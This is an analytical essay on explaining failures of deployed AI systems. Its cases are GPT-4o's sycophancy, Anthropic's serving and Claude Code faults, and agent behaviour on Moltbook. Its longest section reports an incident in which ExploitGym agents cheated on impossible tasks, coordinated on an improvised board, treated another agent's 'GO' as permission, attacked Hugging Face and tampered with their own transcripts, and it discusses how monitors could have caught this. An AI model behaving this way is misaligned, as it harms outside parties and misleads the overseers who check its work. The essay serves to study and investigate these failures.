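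OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the feedback entered the weights. In the last stage of training, OpenAI gives the model prompts, rates its responses with several *reward signals*, and adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to the use of memory. OpenAI believes that these changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

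An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while two newer signals each score the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight and one newer signal has 20 percent, the honest answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. If the main signal has 60 percent and the newer signals have 20 percent each, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. Testing each new signal separately would not have revealed the problem.

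OpenAI has good evidence that the fault lay in the new version of the model, since returning to the earlier version restored more balanced answers. It has weaker evidence about which part of training caused the fault. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each change "may have played a part". A proper test would train further versions, leaving out one change at a time, and OpenAI does not report having done this. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some conversations but had no evidence of a general effect.

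A study of the network alone could have found the sycophancy before release by comparing how often the old and new versions approved when given the same prompts, for instance from users who announce a reckless plan. But someone had to think of testing for sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no such test. Its other tests generally looked good, as did an *A/B test*, in which a small share of users received the new version and the company compared their reactions with those of other users. This was a controlled comparison under realistic conditions, but it missed the fault because it measured users' approval, through thumbs ratings, stated preferences and patterns of use. Approval was a poor check on the new version because its training had just given users' approval more weight. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called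 this the wrong decision.

The same study could not have explained why the new network flattered people more than the old one did. Explaining that requires the reward signals and the user ratings of earlier answers behind them. Perdomo and colleagues describe this kind of feedback, in which a model's outputs help produce the data that shape its successor.

### Faults in the software that serves the model

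In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults in the software and servers that run the models. The models Anthropic meant to serve had not changed.

- *Misrouted requests.* From 5 August, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer texts. This affected 0.8 percent of requests for that model at first. After a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers, the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour.
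- *Corrupted output.* From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few users who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- *A compiler bug.* A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. In late August, Anthropic released new code for selecting tokens, which set off a hidden bug in the compiler for Google's AI chips. The step that finds the most probable tokens then sometimes returned completely wrong results.

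The compiler bug could drop the most probable token. If that happened with the travel network, which gave Hawaii 0.5, Bermuda 0.3 and Madeira 0.2, the sampler would be left with Bermuda at 0.6 and Madeira at 0.4. The system could not recommend Hawaii, although the network had correctly computed that it was the best answer.

In December 2024, Anthropic had encountered a related problem in which the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, and its engineers had added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision between two parts of the calculation, and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the compiler bug. The bug occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and turning on debugging tools could make it appear or disappear. The same prompt might therefore work on one request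 and fail on the next.

The strongest evidence for the compiler bug was a short piece of code that gave wrong results on Google's chips and correct ones on ordinary processors. Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it relied on user reports that were consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the new code there as a precaution. The bug's existence is therefore well established, but it is less certain how many of the complaints about each model it caused.

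Anthropic's regular evaluations had missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so an occasional bad token may not change the final answer. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The misrouting affected users unevenly, which averages hid. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during the period had at least one message misrouted. After one request went to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation tended to go there too, so some people had problems throughout while others noticed nothing.

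Engineers could not have found these faults by studying the weights alone, because the weights still gave the intended probabilities on correctly working software. But studying the weights can show engineers what probabilities to expect for a certain input. If a server gives different ones, the fault must lie in the serving. Anthropic applied the same idea to a single step of the calculation when it compared two kinds of processor.

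### Changes to the scaffold of a coding agent

Complaints about Claude Code rose again in the spring of 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes to the product around the models were responsible. The weights were not at fault, and this time the servers were working properly.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The default setting for reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Answers came faster, but users found the agent less intelligent |
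| The scaffold deleted old reasoning from conversations that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| A new line in the system prompt limited the length of messages | 16 to 20 April | One evaluation fell by 3 percent |

Anthropic used a different kind of evidence for each. For the prompt, it ran an experiment much like those on role labels and memory, removing lines from the prompt and repeating a broad set of evaluations. The limit on length lowered the score on one evaluation for both models tested. For the deleted reasoning, the engineers found the error in the code. It made the server keep only the latest piece of reasoning on each request, so the agent continued with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. For the effort setting, Anthropic knew from its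 own tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results. It had accepted this in exchange for speed, until users said they preferred better results to faster ones.

A model-level explanation could account for the repetitive behaviour, since a network cannot keep to a plan that is missing from its input. Explaining why the reasoning was missing required the scaffold's code, as expected from the input claim. A researcher would have noticed the gap by reading the complete text that reached the network, but not by reading only the conversation on a user's screen.

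Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the deletion bug. According to InfoQ (2026), they were using different builds of the product, the bug appeared only in conversations left idle, and the evaluations were too narrow to catch the effect of the new prompt. An unrelated experiment in how the product displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public build.

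InfoQ also describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing files first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms closely match Anthropic's account, though the postmortem does not confirm everything she reported.

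An audit of logs can establish that behaviour changed, but finding the cause is much harder. Between 26 March and 7 April, the lower effort setting and the deletion bug were both active, and either could lead an agent to look around less before editing. Someone who knew about the one-hour rule could have compared sessions with and without a long pause, but an outsider who didn't know the rule had little reason to do so.

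### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style discussion site where only AI agents can post, comment and vote. Agents register through software and may link their account to a human operator. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) stresses that many of them have other work, such as being personal assistants or coding agents. It reproduces a homepage listing more than 2.8 million agents, 17,900 communities, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. If those counts are right, well over a million registered agents had no posts, so the number of accounts overstates the number of active participants.

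The site attracted attention because agents wrote about their tasks, their operators and being watched. These posts could have several causes. An operator may have told the agent what to write. The site's instructions, which agents read when they join, may have encouraged such posts. The model may write this way whenever a prompt puts it on a social network. Or the agents may have influenced one another, and only in that case would the behaviour be a product of the group.

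Several of the studies cannot separate what an agent does on its own from what its operator told it to do. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats the site as a society of over two million agents with no human users involved. It analyses posts by counting short sequences of words and by using a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. These methods can detect whether agents come to write more alike, but not who decided what an agent should write about. An operator who writes an agent's instructions can shape every post without visiting the site.

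*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranks accounts by *betweenness*, a measure of how often an account lies on the shortest path between two others. The top account (0.100) is described in its profile as an independent publication about fashion, music, technology and art. The sixth-ranked account (0.018) offers a tool for connecting agents to Moltbook. Others near the top advertise cryptocurrency research, a service for tipping agents and help with launching digital tokens. These descriptions suggest that people set up some of the most central accounts for their own purposes. But they are weak evidence about any single post, because an agent with a commercial purpose can still choose its own words, and an agent may also have written its own description.

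*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) finds that the network resembles human ones on a large scale, because short chains of contacts connect nearly all the agents, but that the agents have few sustained exchanges. The paper suggests that they may be producing a thin imitation of social media, or that they may have a kind of social behaviour that differs sharply from human conversation. Data on who replied to whom can't show which interpretation is correct.

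Changes in the site's instructions give better evidence about causes. *Form Without Function* (2026) compares behaviour before and after such changes. Posting volume, comment and upvote rates, and the amount of spam shifted when the instructions did, so the paper attributes them to the instructions. The agents' similar self-presentation, flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same, and the paper attributes these to the models. Strict limits changed behaviour overnight, whereas agents largely ignored advice. The paper also finds that agents hardly ever argue or return one another's attention, and concludes that instructions explain the site's dynamics better than the models' abilities do.

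The first half of this inference is fairly strong. If behaviour changes overnight, just as a rule changes, coincidence is possible but unlikely. The second half is weaker because a trait that survives a change in the site's instructions might come from the model, but might equally come from anything else that stayed the same, such as the scaffold's default persona or the operators' own prompts. Swapping the model while keeping the scaffold and instructions would test this. Researchers could also show a single copy of the model a typical page from the site and ask it to reply. If it used the same tone without any earlier contact with other agents, the tone could be explained without a group effect.

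None of these comparisons isolates the effect of human prompting. *Form Without Function* examines the platform's instructions, but the operators' instructions are private. Researchers could register their own agents, give half of them a neutral instruction, tell the other half to promote something, and track both groups. They would then know what people had told those agents, but only for a tiny part of the site.

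### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through one specified weakness. The company ran tens of thousands of agents at once and intended each to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

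Two reports came out on 26 August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises OpenAI's own investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the message board and about 1,300 *transcripts*, each of which records one agent's actions and written reasoning. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Both reports describe what the agents "believed" and "wanted" as shorthand for what the agents wrote in their reasoning and how they then acted.

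#### Why the agents did it

Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that the specified weakness is useless in 30 to 40 percent of the tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out the answers that the benchmark expected. But some had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its answer. METR judges that the attack was mainly meant to find out how this scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Many agents already had the right answer and carried on anyway, which supports this reading. But OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so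 the attack could not have improved their scores.

This explanation combines the model's tendency to persist and cheat with two facts about its surroundings: some tasks were impossible, and the scorer differed from the published description. Someone studying the network could in principle find the tendency and, with the right input, the false belief, but they couldn't tell from the input that the belief was false.

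#### What the message board added

The board let agents take up work that others had begun. One agent with a large remaining budget became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the others. METR found that the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, although the group never found the general method of cheating it was looking for.

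Messages also changed what individual agents were willing to do. OpenAI describes one agent that had stopped because its instructions did not cover an attack on an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the attack. But of 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined, some perhaps only briefly.

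These figures resemble a response function but are not one, because the agents that joined early wrote the messages that later ones read, and the attack seemed more promising as it progressed. One cannot tell from the participation rate alone whether an agent joined because many others had, because a coordinator asked it to, or because it would have judged the attack useful anyway.

#### Training and safeguards

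OpenAI says training was part of the cause. It searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the internal model and found that probing the limits of the test environment and exchanging messages without permission both became more common as the run went on. Training had reinforced the probing, and OpenAI believes the messaging grew out of exercises in which agents were allowed to work together. The rising rates fit this explanation, but they would also rise if a more capable model simply found more opportunities. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require a second run without the suspected exercises.

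OpenAI's clearest evidence about how the software around a model affects its behavior comes from an evaluation built after the incident, which measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. With the harness and system prompt that ChatGPT uses in production, the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100, so the same weights can be far more dangerous in some software than in others. The comparison changes the harness and the prompt together, so it does not show which one matters. A hundredfold fall could also mean a drop from 50 percent to 0.5 percent or from 1 percent to 0.01 percent.

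The tests in July also ran without the monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere, in which another model reads an agent's reasoning and raises an alarm. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. This claim may be somewhat optimistic, because the company improved the monitors during its investigation, with the incident in mind.

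#### How sure the investigators were

METR is more confident about which agents took part than about why they did. To check its records, it picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of activity on the board, though the transcripts record only a little over 90 percent because many have small gaps. Some agents had also tampered with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain a command or result that was not the real one. All the cases METR found were small and obvious trials, but skilful tampering would be harder to find.

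The agents' reasons are harder to establish. The transcripts were so long that METR had to rely on AI analysts running on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an analyst failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it was deliberately misleading the investigators, though the investigators noticed no instance of this.

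Some of the numbers depend heavily on definitions. METR reports that at least 20 percent of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria came to about 50 percent. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time, and METR does not know why. The decline of the attack is therefore not evidence that the agents had lost interest or changed their minds.

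METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR thinks an investigation of that scope could take weeks or months. OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was removed.

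Testing the model alone would probably have revealed the danger of the attack, but only to someone who already suspected that agents in separate tests might communicate. A researcher could have given a single copy of the model an impossible task together with messages from other agents, and measured how often it joined in. After the incident, the messages for such a test were available, but OpenAI had deactivated the internal model and restricted access to it, so METR could not question it.

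### Missing comparisons and incomplete records

These cases contain combinations of conditions that researchers would probably not think to put into an experiment. A laboratory study of group behaviour might include a message board, but it would be less likely to combine one with impossible tasks, a misunderstanding about the scorer and hundreds of agents with days of computing time left. Observation is also the only way to find out how often a fault reaches users. One fault, for example, sent messages from 30 percent of Claude Code users to the wrong server.

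These observations come from real use, but several things usually change together and no unchanged group remains for comparison. Companies can partly make up for this by undoing changes one at a time, since a fault that disappears when one change is reversed probably came from that change. But a company with angry users has good reason to reverse everything as fast as it can. OpenAI restored the whole earlier version of GPT-4o, which ended the sycophancy but also removed the chance to see which part of the update had caused it.

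Baumann and Starnini note that social scientists usually have to infer how people respond to one another from observations of this kind, whereas researchers can question an AI agent directly and as often as they like. Researchers can therefore take realistic inputs from the record of an incident and vary them one at a time in an experiment. Both steps require access to the model and to complete logs, which outsiders seldom have. Anthropic's engineers could not freely read users' conversations, and researchers studying Moltbook cannot read most operators' instructions.

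METR's transcripts include only agents that had contact with the message board, so they cannot be used to compare those agents with the tens of thousands that never found it. OpenAI reports that agents with very high reasoning effort were mainly responsible for the incident. Longer reasoning may lead agents to riskier plans, or agents that work longer may have more time to come across the board. Comparing agents that had worked for the same length of time would help decide between these explanations.

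Companies also investigate failures that someone noticed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes some of the reporting processes that new regulations require as underdeveloped, which makes it hard to collect even those failures in a consistent form. Cases in which the same conditions did no harm are even less likely to be reported. Several researchers told METR that the models involved had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May 2026. To estimate how likely such a board is to lead to an attack, investigators would need to know how many there were and what happened on the others.

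## Proposals for what a system-level explanation must contain

OpenAI, Anthropic and METR decided case by case which records to examine and when they had found the cause of a failure. Several research groups have tried to specify generally what an explanation of a whole AI system should contain. Their proposals differ on what the explanation is for, and most are arguments or designs with little testing.

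### Following a cause through a run

Zhu and colleagues imagine an investigator who can explain every component of an agent but still cannot tell why it failed. If the travel agent reads a photographed letter and books the wrong week, the investigator may have a *saliency map*, which marks the pixels that most affected how the agent read the letter. The investigator may also have a list of attention weights, which show the tokens the network drew on while planning, and a log of tool calls. Pixels, tokens and actions have no common scale, so it is hard to tell whether a misread date mattered more than a badly chosen search.

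Errors can also go unnoticed for several steps. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a mistake in perception at step *t* limits the agent's reasoning at *t* + 2, affects its choice of tool at *t* + 4 and causes a visible failure only at *t* + 7. An explanation of the last action may be correct but reveal no fault, because the action made sense given its input. In a busy service, many users' runs also overlap, so investigators have to work out which request failed, and whether the agent made a bad decision or requests were competing for the same computing resources.

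Zhu and colleagues therefore want methods that trace causes across steps, track how errors spread, translate between different kinds of component explanation, and keep overlapping runs apart. Engineers can largely keep runs apart by giving each request an identifier and attaching it to every later call. But an identifier does not show that other people's requests changed the batch size, which altered the answers about Feynman's birthplace.

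Translation is harder because causal abstraction can test a proposed translation, but someone has to propose it. Investigators can sometimes avoid translating by comparing how much different changes affect the outcome. If correcting the misread date raises the chance of the right booking from 10 to 85 percent, and changing the search raises it only to 15 percent, the date mattered more. The two effects can be compared even though one change concerns pixels and the other a tool.

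### Dividing the credit among components

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, puts such effects on a common scale. It divides a group's result among its members by adding them one at a time, recording how much each improves the result on joining, and averaging over all possible orders. For a system with *n* parts, the share of part *i* is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

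where the sum covers every subset *S* that leaves out part *i*, and *v*(*S*) is how well the system does with only the parts in *S*. A popular tool called SHAP uses this method to divide a model's prediction among its input features.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the method does not work for agents. An agent without perception cannot plan, and one without a planner has no use for tools, so most subsets of components either have no defined performance or fail trivially. They also argue that the method requires contributions that add up independently, while an agent's components multiply one another's effects.

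Zhu and colleagues are right that deleting whole components gives a useless answer, as an invented example shows. An agent makes the right booking 72 percent of the time when it has both its search tool and its planner, and never when either is missing. If a system that cannot run counts as having a success rate of zero, the formula gives each component 36 percentage points. With ten indispensable components, 1,023 of the 1,024 subsets fail and each component gets a tenth of the credit. The calculation works, but an engineer learns from it only that every component is necessary.

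One can instead replace components. Suppose the company has upgraded both. The old search tool found the right fare 50 percent of the time and the new one does so 90 percent of the time. The old planner used the fare correctly 60 percent of the time and the new one manages 80 percent. The agent succeeds only if both do their part, so the rates multiply:

| | Old planner | New planner |
|---|---|---|
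| Old search tool | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| New search tool | 54 percent | 72 percent |

Let *v*(*S*) now be the success rate when the components in *S* are new and the others are old. The system runs with every such combination. The search tool's share of the improvement is the average of 24 and 32 points, or 28, and the planner's is the average of 10 and 18, or 14. These shares add up to the full gain of 42 points, even though the components multiply each other's effects. The Shapley formula works for any *v*, and only the final shares have to add up. The argument is therefore an objection to deleting whole components, but not to using the Shapley value.

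The replacement has to be chosen with care, because different replacements give different Shapley values. If the old search tool had found the right fare 70 percent of the time, its upgrade would get 14 points and the planner's 16. The planner's upgrade would then have the larger share, even though today's system is the same. Some combinations of old and new components may also fail to run, for instance if the new planner writes requests that the old tool cannot read. And the shares are averages over many runs, so they do not show how an error at one step led to a failure at another. Researchers have also estimated Shapley values for the steps of a single run, which comes closer to showing this.

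### Five layers and a hospital example

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, propose a framework that combines several kinds of analysis. They call it ATLIS, and it has five layers:

1. Real-time monitoring tracks what the agents visibly do.
2. Circuit analysis examines the inside of the networks.
3. A bridging layer connects circuits to the agents' higher-level reasoning.
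4. Multi-agent analysis looks at how the agents coordinate.
5. A safety layer checks whether the system stays within its objectives and limits.

Each layer has tasks at five stages of a system's life, from before release, through normal operation, to the response to an incident and the lessons drawn afterwards. The Vector Institute's *Agentic Lifecycle & Integrated Interpretability Stack for Agentic Systems* sets out these tasks in a grid, including simulating an agent's expected behaviour before release and setting the limits of its autonomy. Monitoring needs few enough resources to run all the time, but extracting full circuits is resource-intensive, so *Position* reserves deeper analysis for incidents.

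In the example from the conference slides, an AI system's referrals to palliative care (care that relieves the symptoms of serious illness) begin to drift. Layer 1 flags the drift. Layers 2 to 4 trace it to how the system weights its memory and to a handoff between components. Layer 5 checks the safety limits and alerts a clinician.

Some invented details can show what each layer would have to establish. Suppose one agent keeps notes on each patient and passes a summary to another, which recommends referrals. Old notes that call a patient stable come to outweigh new reports of pain, and the summary leaves the pain out. Monitoring shows that referrals have fallen from 12 to 7 per hundred patients, but this could also be because the patients are healthier. Comparing the notes with the summary reveals the omission without circuit analysis. To show that the omission caused a missed referral,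 someone would have to restore the report of pain to the summary and check whether the second agent then recommends a referral.

An early draft of the Vector Institute's project page calls the example an "illustrative case study". The slides give no number of patients, detection rate or comparison with another method, so the example cannot support their claim that model-centric methods miss this kind of failure. Whether those methods would miss it depends on how the notes are selected, which the slides don't specify. If the network receives all the notes and gives too much weight to the old ones, studying the network on that input could reveal the fault, but if a program selects the notes before they reach the network, the fault is in the scaffold.

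### Evidence from several channels

A different way to organise the evidence comes from artificial life, a field that builds systems with lifelike behaviour in order to study how such behaviour arises. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, propose groups of language-model agents as a new kind of system for this research. Traditional ones, such as the Game of Life, are easy to understand because each part follows a simple rule. Each part of a group of agents is far more complicated, but researchers can question it. Najarro and colleagues list six channels of evidence:

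- *Behavioural*: how outputs vary with inputs.
- *Attributional*: which parts of the input, or which components of the network, are responsible for an output.
- *Concept-based*: which features are active inside the network.
- *Mechanistic*: which circuits carry out a computation.
- *Agentic*: what the agent writes while reasoning, and what it answers when asked about a decision.
- *Stigmergic*: what agents leave behind in their surroundings, such as shared files and tool calls. The word comes from biology, where it describes insects that coordinate through traces they leave.

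The first four come from an earlier classification of methods for single networks. The last two are additions for agents. Researchers can learn a good deal from the stigmergic channel without access to activations. In one simulated society, they used the agents' recorded memories to reconstruct how news had spread and how social ties had multiplied. Experimenters can also edit shared files and notes, then run the group again to test what they observed.

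Najarro and colleagues accept that what agents write about themselves can be deceptive or incomplete, and recommend combining channels until they converge. This helps more when the channels' errors are independent. Two channels that are each wrong 10 percent of the time will both be wrong in only 1 percent of cases if the errors are independent, but in as many as 10 percent if the errors share a cause. An agent's answer to a question and the note it left in a file come from the same network, and the agent may have read the note before answering. Activations and the server's logs give a better check. Even logs need protection, since some agents in the attack on Hugging Face tampered with their transcripts.

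Najarro and colleagues also expect a result about a group to hold when incidental choices change, such as the wording of a prompt. If it does not, it may be an artefact of the experiment.

### Explanations that help people predict

Zhu and colleagues would judge an explanation less by how accurately it represents a model's internals than by whether it helps people predict, prevent and diagnose failures. They want specialists to carry out realistic oversight tasks while researchers measure whether the resulting interventions make the system safer. They also want test systems with planted faults, so that the correct diagnosis is known. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad (2026) similarly proposes evaluating interpretability by practical outcomes, while leaving room for exploratory research.

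*Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems* (Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, COINE workshop 2026) defines a useful explanation as one that contains true information and helps its recipient make better inferences from past observations than they could without it. This improvement can be measured. If an operator correctly predicts 60 of 100 new bookings after reading old logs, and 80 after also reading an explanation, the gain is 20 correct predictions.

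The condition about truth matters because a false explanation can improve predictions too. Suppose the travel agent books Bermuda because the company told it to favour partner hotels, all of which are there. The false explanation that the agent dislikes Hawaii predicts its bookings as well as the true one until a hotel in Hawaii becomes a partner. A test should therefore include runs in which someone has changed the system, as the epidemic surrogates trained without lockdowns also showed. A purely practical standard would also accept an alarm that recognises failing runs by their length, which might prevent many failures without explaining any. Zhu and colleagues' demand for better diagnosis partly addresses this problem, but an explanation must still be faithful to what happened inside the system.

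A system-level explanation must also do more than make people feel informed. *Atlas* (2026) describes a workspace that links the outputs of a long research task to the decisions an AI agent made along the way. In a study with 14 researchers, participants reported that the workspace made decisions more transparent, gave them more confidence in acting on the results and reduced their workload. These self-ratings do not establish that the researchers understood the runs correctly. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that domain experts trust explanations that match what they already believe, which is a reason to be wary of confidence as a measure of understanding.

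Different people need different explanations of the same event. Woodgate and colleagues distinguish a system's users, the people its decisions affect, regulators and builders. Someone who was refused a loan may want to know what would have changed the decision, while an engineer wants to know which component to repair.

Woodgate and colleagues distinguish *aggregate groups* of agents, whose members act individually, from *jointly acting groups*, whose members share an intention and plan together. They suggest explaining an aggregate group's behaviour by the history of causes behind its members' actions, and a jointly acting group's behaviour by its intentions. The agents in the naming game are an aggregate group, because none of them was trying to establish a convention. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are harder to classify. Some followed a coordinator's assignments, but others refused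 or tried to stop the attack, so a single intention cannot explain what the whole group did.

An explanation may change the behavior it explains if the system's agents receive it. Woodgate and colleagues mention a traffic study in which telling every queuing driver about an extra road can lengthen everyone's delay. An explanation that helps one person predict a system could likewise stop helping once all the system's agents have read it.

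### Failures of control

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), which predates language-model agents, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Managers, operators and software each impose limits on the level below and receive feedback about it. A controller acts on its model of the process, and an accident can follow when that model is wrong, even if no part is broken. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Its software probably registered a signal produced when the legs unfolded as contact with the ground and shut down the engines too early.

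On this approach, an explanation of the Hugging Face attack would cover the agents' reasons for joining as well as the failed isolation and missing monitoring that left the staff with a false picture of events. These failures are not in the networks' weights. After an accident, though, it is easy to name some control that would have prevented it. Investigators can test such a claim if they can restore the missing control in a rerun, or at least apply it to the recorded events.

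In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that seeing inside an algorithm does not by itself make anyone accountable for it. They recommend examining people, institutions and code together, and they warn that looking at a system at one moment can miss how it changes. The complaints about Claude Code fit this warning, since their three causes took effect at different times. Almost anyone could have some connection with a system, so it is hard to decide whom to include. Craver's test for components offers one limit, by which an organisation belongs in the explanation of an outcome if the outcome would have changed had the organisation acted differently.

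Accountability also requires a record that outsiders can check. *Responsible generation and evaluation of agentic AI* asks that each run leave enough evidence for someone who was absent to reconstruct the agent's actions, the information behind them, the controls in force and the role of human judgement. The paper assesses whether this evidence is complete separately from whether the agent's work was correct or safe. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose a standard "Minimal Explanation Packet" containing a summary of the plan, the inputs and outputs of tools, information about policies and fairness, and hashes of the evidence. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if someone edits the file. It can reveal later tampering, but not whether the agent originally entered a false result. Raza and colleagues leave tests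 of the packet with real systems and users to future work.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate duties for models and systems. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested each model, and give businesses that build on it the information those businesses need. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk, must also run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025.

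The duties for a system depend mostly on its use. For high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, Raza and colleagues mention logging, human oversight, information for users and monitoring after release. These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

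Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a system-level explanation. A person can ask an organisation to explain a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision. For example, a bank would have to explain whether an employee reviewed the AI system's recommendation before refusing a loan. An account of the network's circuits would not include this information. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it depends on the category of high-risk systems, so it is unclear how much people can use it before December 2027.

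The law leaves some technical questions open. Raza and colleagues point out that the explanation methods that such rules refer to were mostly developed for static models. A duty to keep logs also does not settle what to do when two companies' agents negotiate and each company holds only half of the record.

The table below compares the main requirements. Those that name a specific cause or prediction are the easiest to refute. A requirement to examine a whole arrangement of people and software is harder to refute, because an explanation can always cover more of it.

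| Requirement | Who asks for it | Does a tool meet it? | What would show that it is unmet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete record of the run | Raza and colleagues; *Responsible generation and evaluation of agentic AI*; the EU AI Act, in its logging duties | Partly. Logs are common, but can have gaps or false entries | An outsider cannot reconstruct a known run from the record |
| Causes traced across steps | Zhu and colleagues | Partly, where engineers can restore and rerun the system | Removing the supposed cause leaves the outcome unchanged |
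| Translation between component explanations | Zhu and colleagues | No general tool, though causal abstraction can test a proposed translation | The two accounts predict different effects for the same intervention |
| Separation of overlapping runs | Zhu and colleagues | Partly. Identifiers separate requests but miss effects of shared servers | Investigators blame the wrong request for a planted fault |
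| Agreement between channels of evidence | Najarro and colleagues | Partly. Tools exist for each channel, but there is no settled rule for combining them | An agent's stated reason conflicts with the effect of changing its input |
| True information that improves people's predictions | Woodgate and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues ask for the practical benefit | Not established. The results for *Atlas* are users' own ratings | People predict no better with the explanation, or it proves false |
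| The controls and feedback that failed | Leveson | Investigators can apply her method, but it relies on their judgement | The same failure happens with the missing control restored |
| The people and institutions involved | Ananny and Crawford | No | Hard to show, unless one first agrees which parties count |
| The system's role in a decision about a person | Article 86 of the EU AI Act | No standard tool. The organisation has to provide the explanation | The explanation omits the system's role or contradicts the record. "Meaningful" is open to dispute |

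## Testing explanations by replay and intervention

The most direct way to test an explanation is to remove the supposed cause and see whether the outcome changes. Few published explanations of agent failures have been tested this way. Most come from a person or a language model reading the trace of a finished run and judging what went wrong. A trace is the recorded sequence of inputs, messages, tool calls and outputs.

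### Sorting failures into types

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that agents, unlike ordinary programs, often fail without any error message, so reading the trace is a sensible start. To read traces systematically, researchers draw up a taxonomy, a fixed list of failure types, and label each trace with the types that apply.

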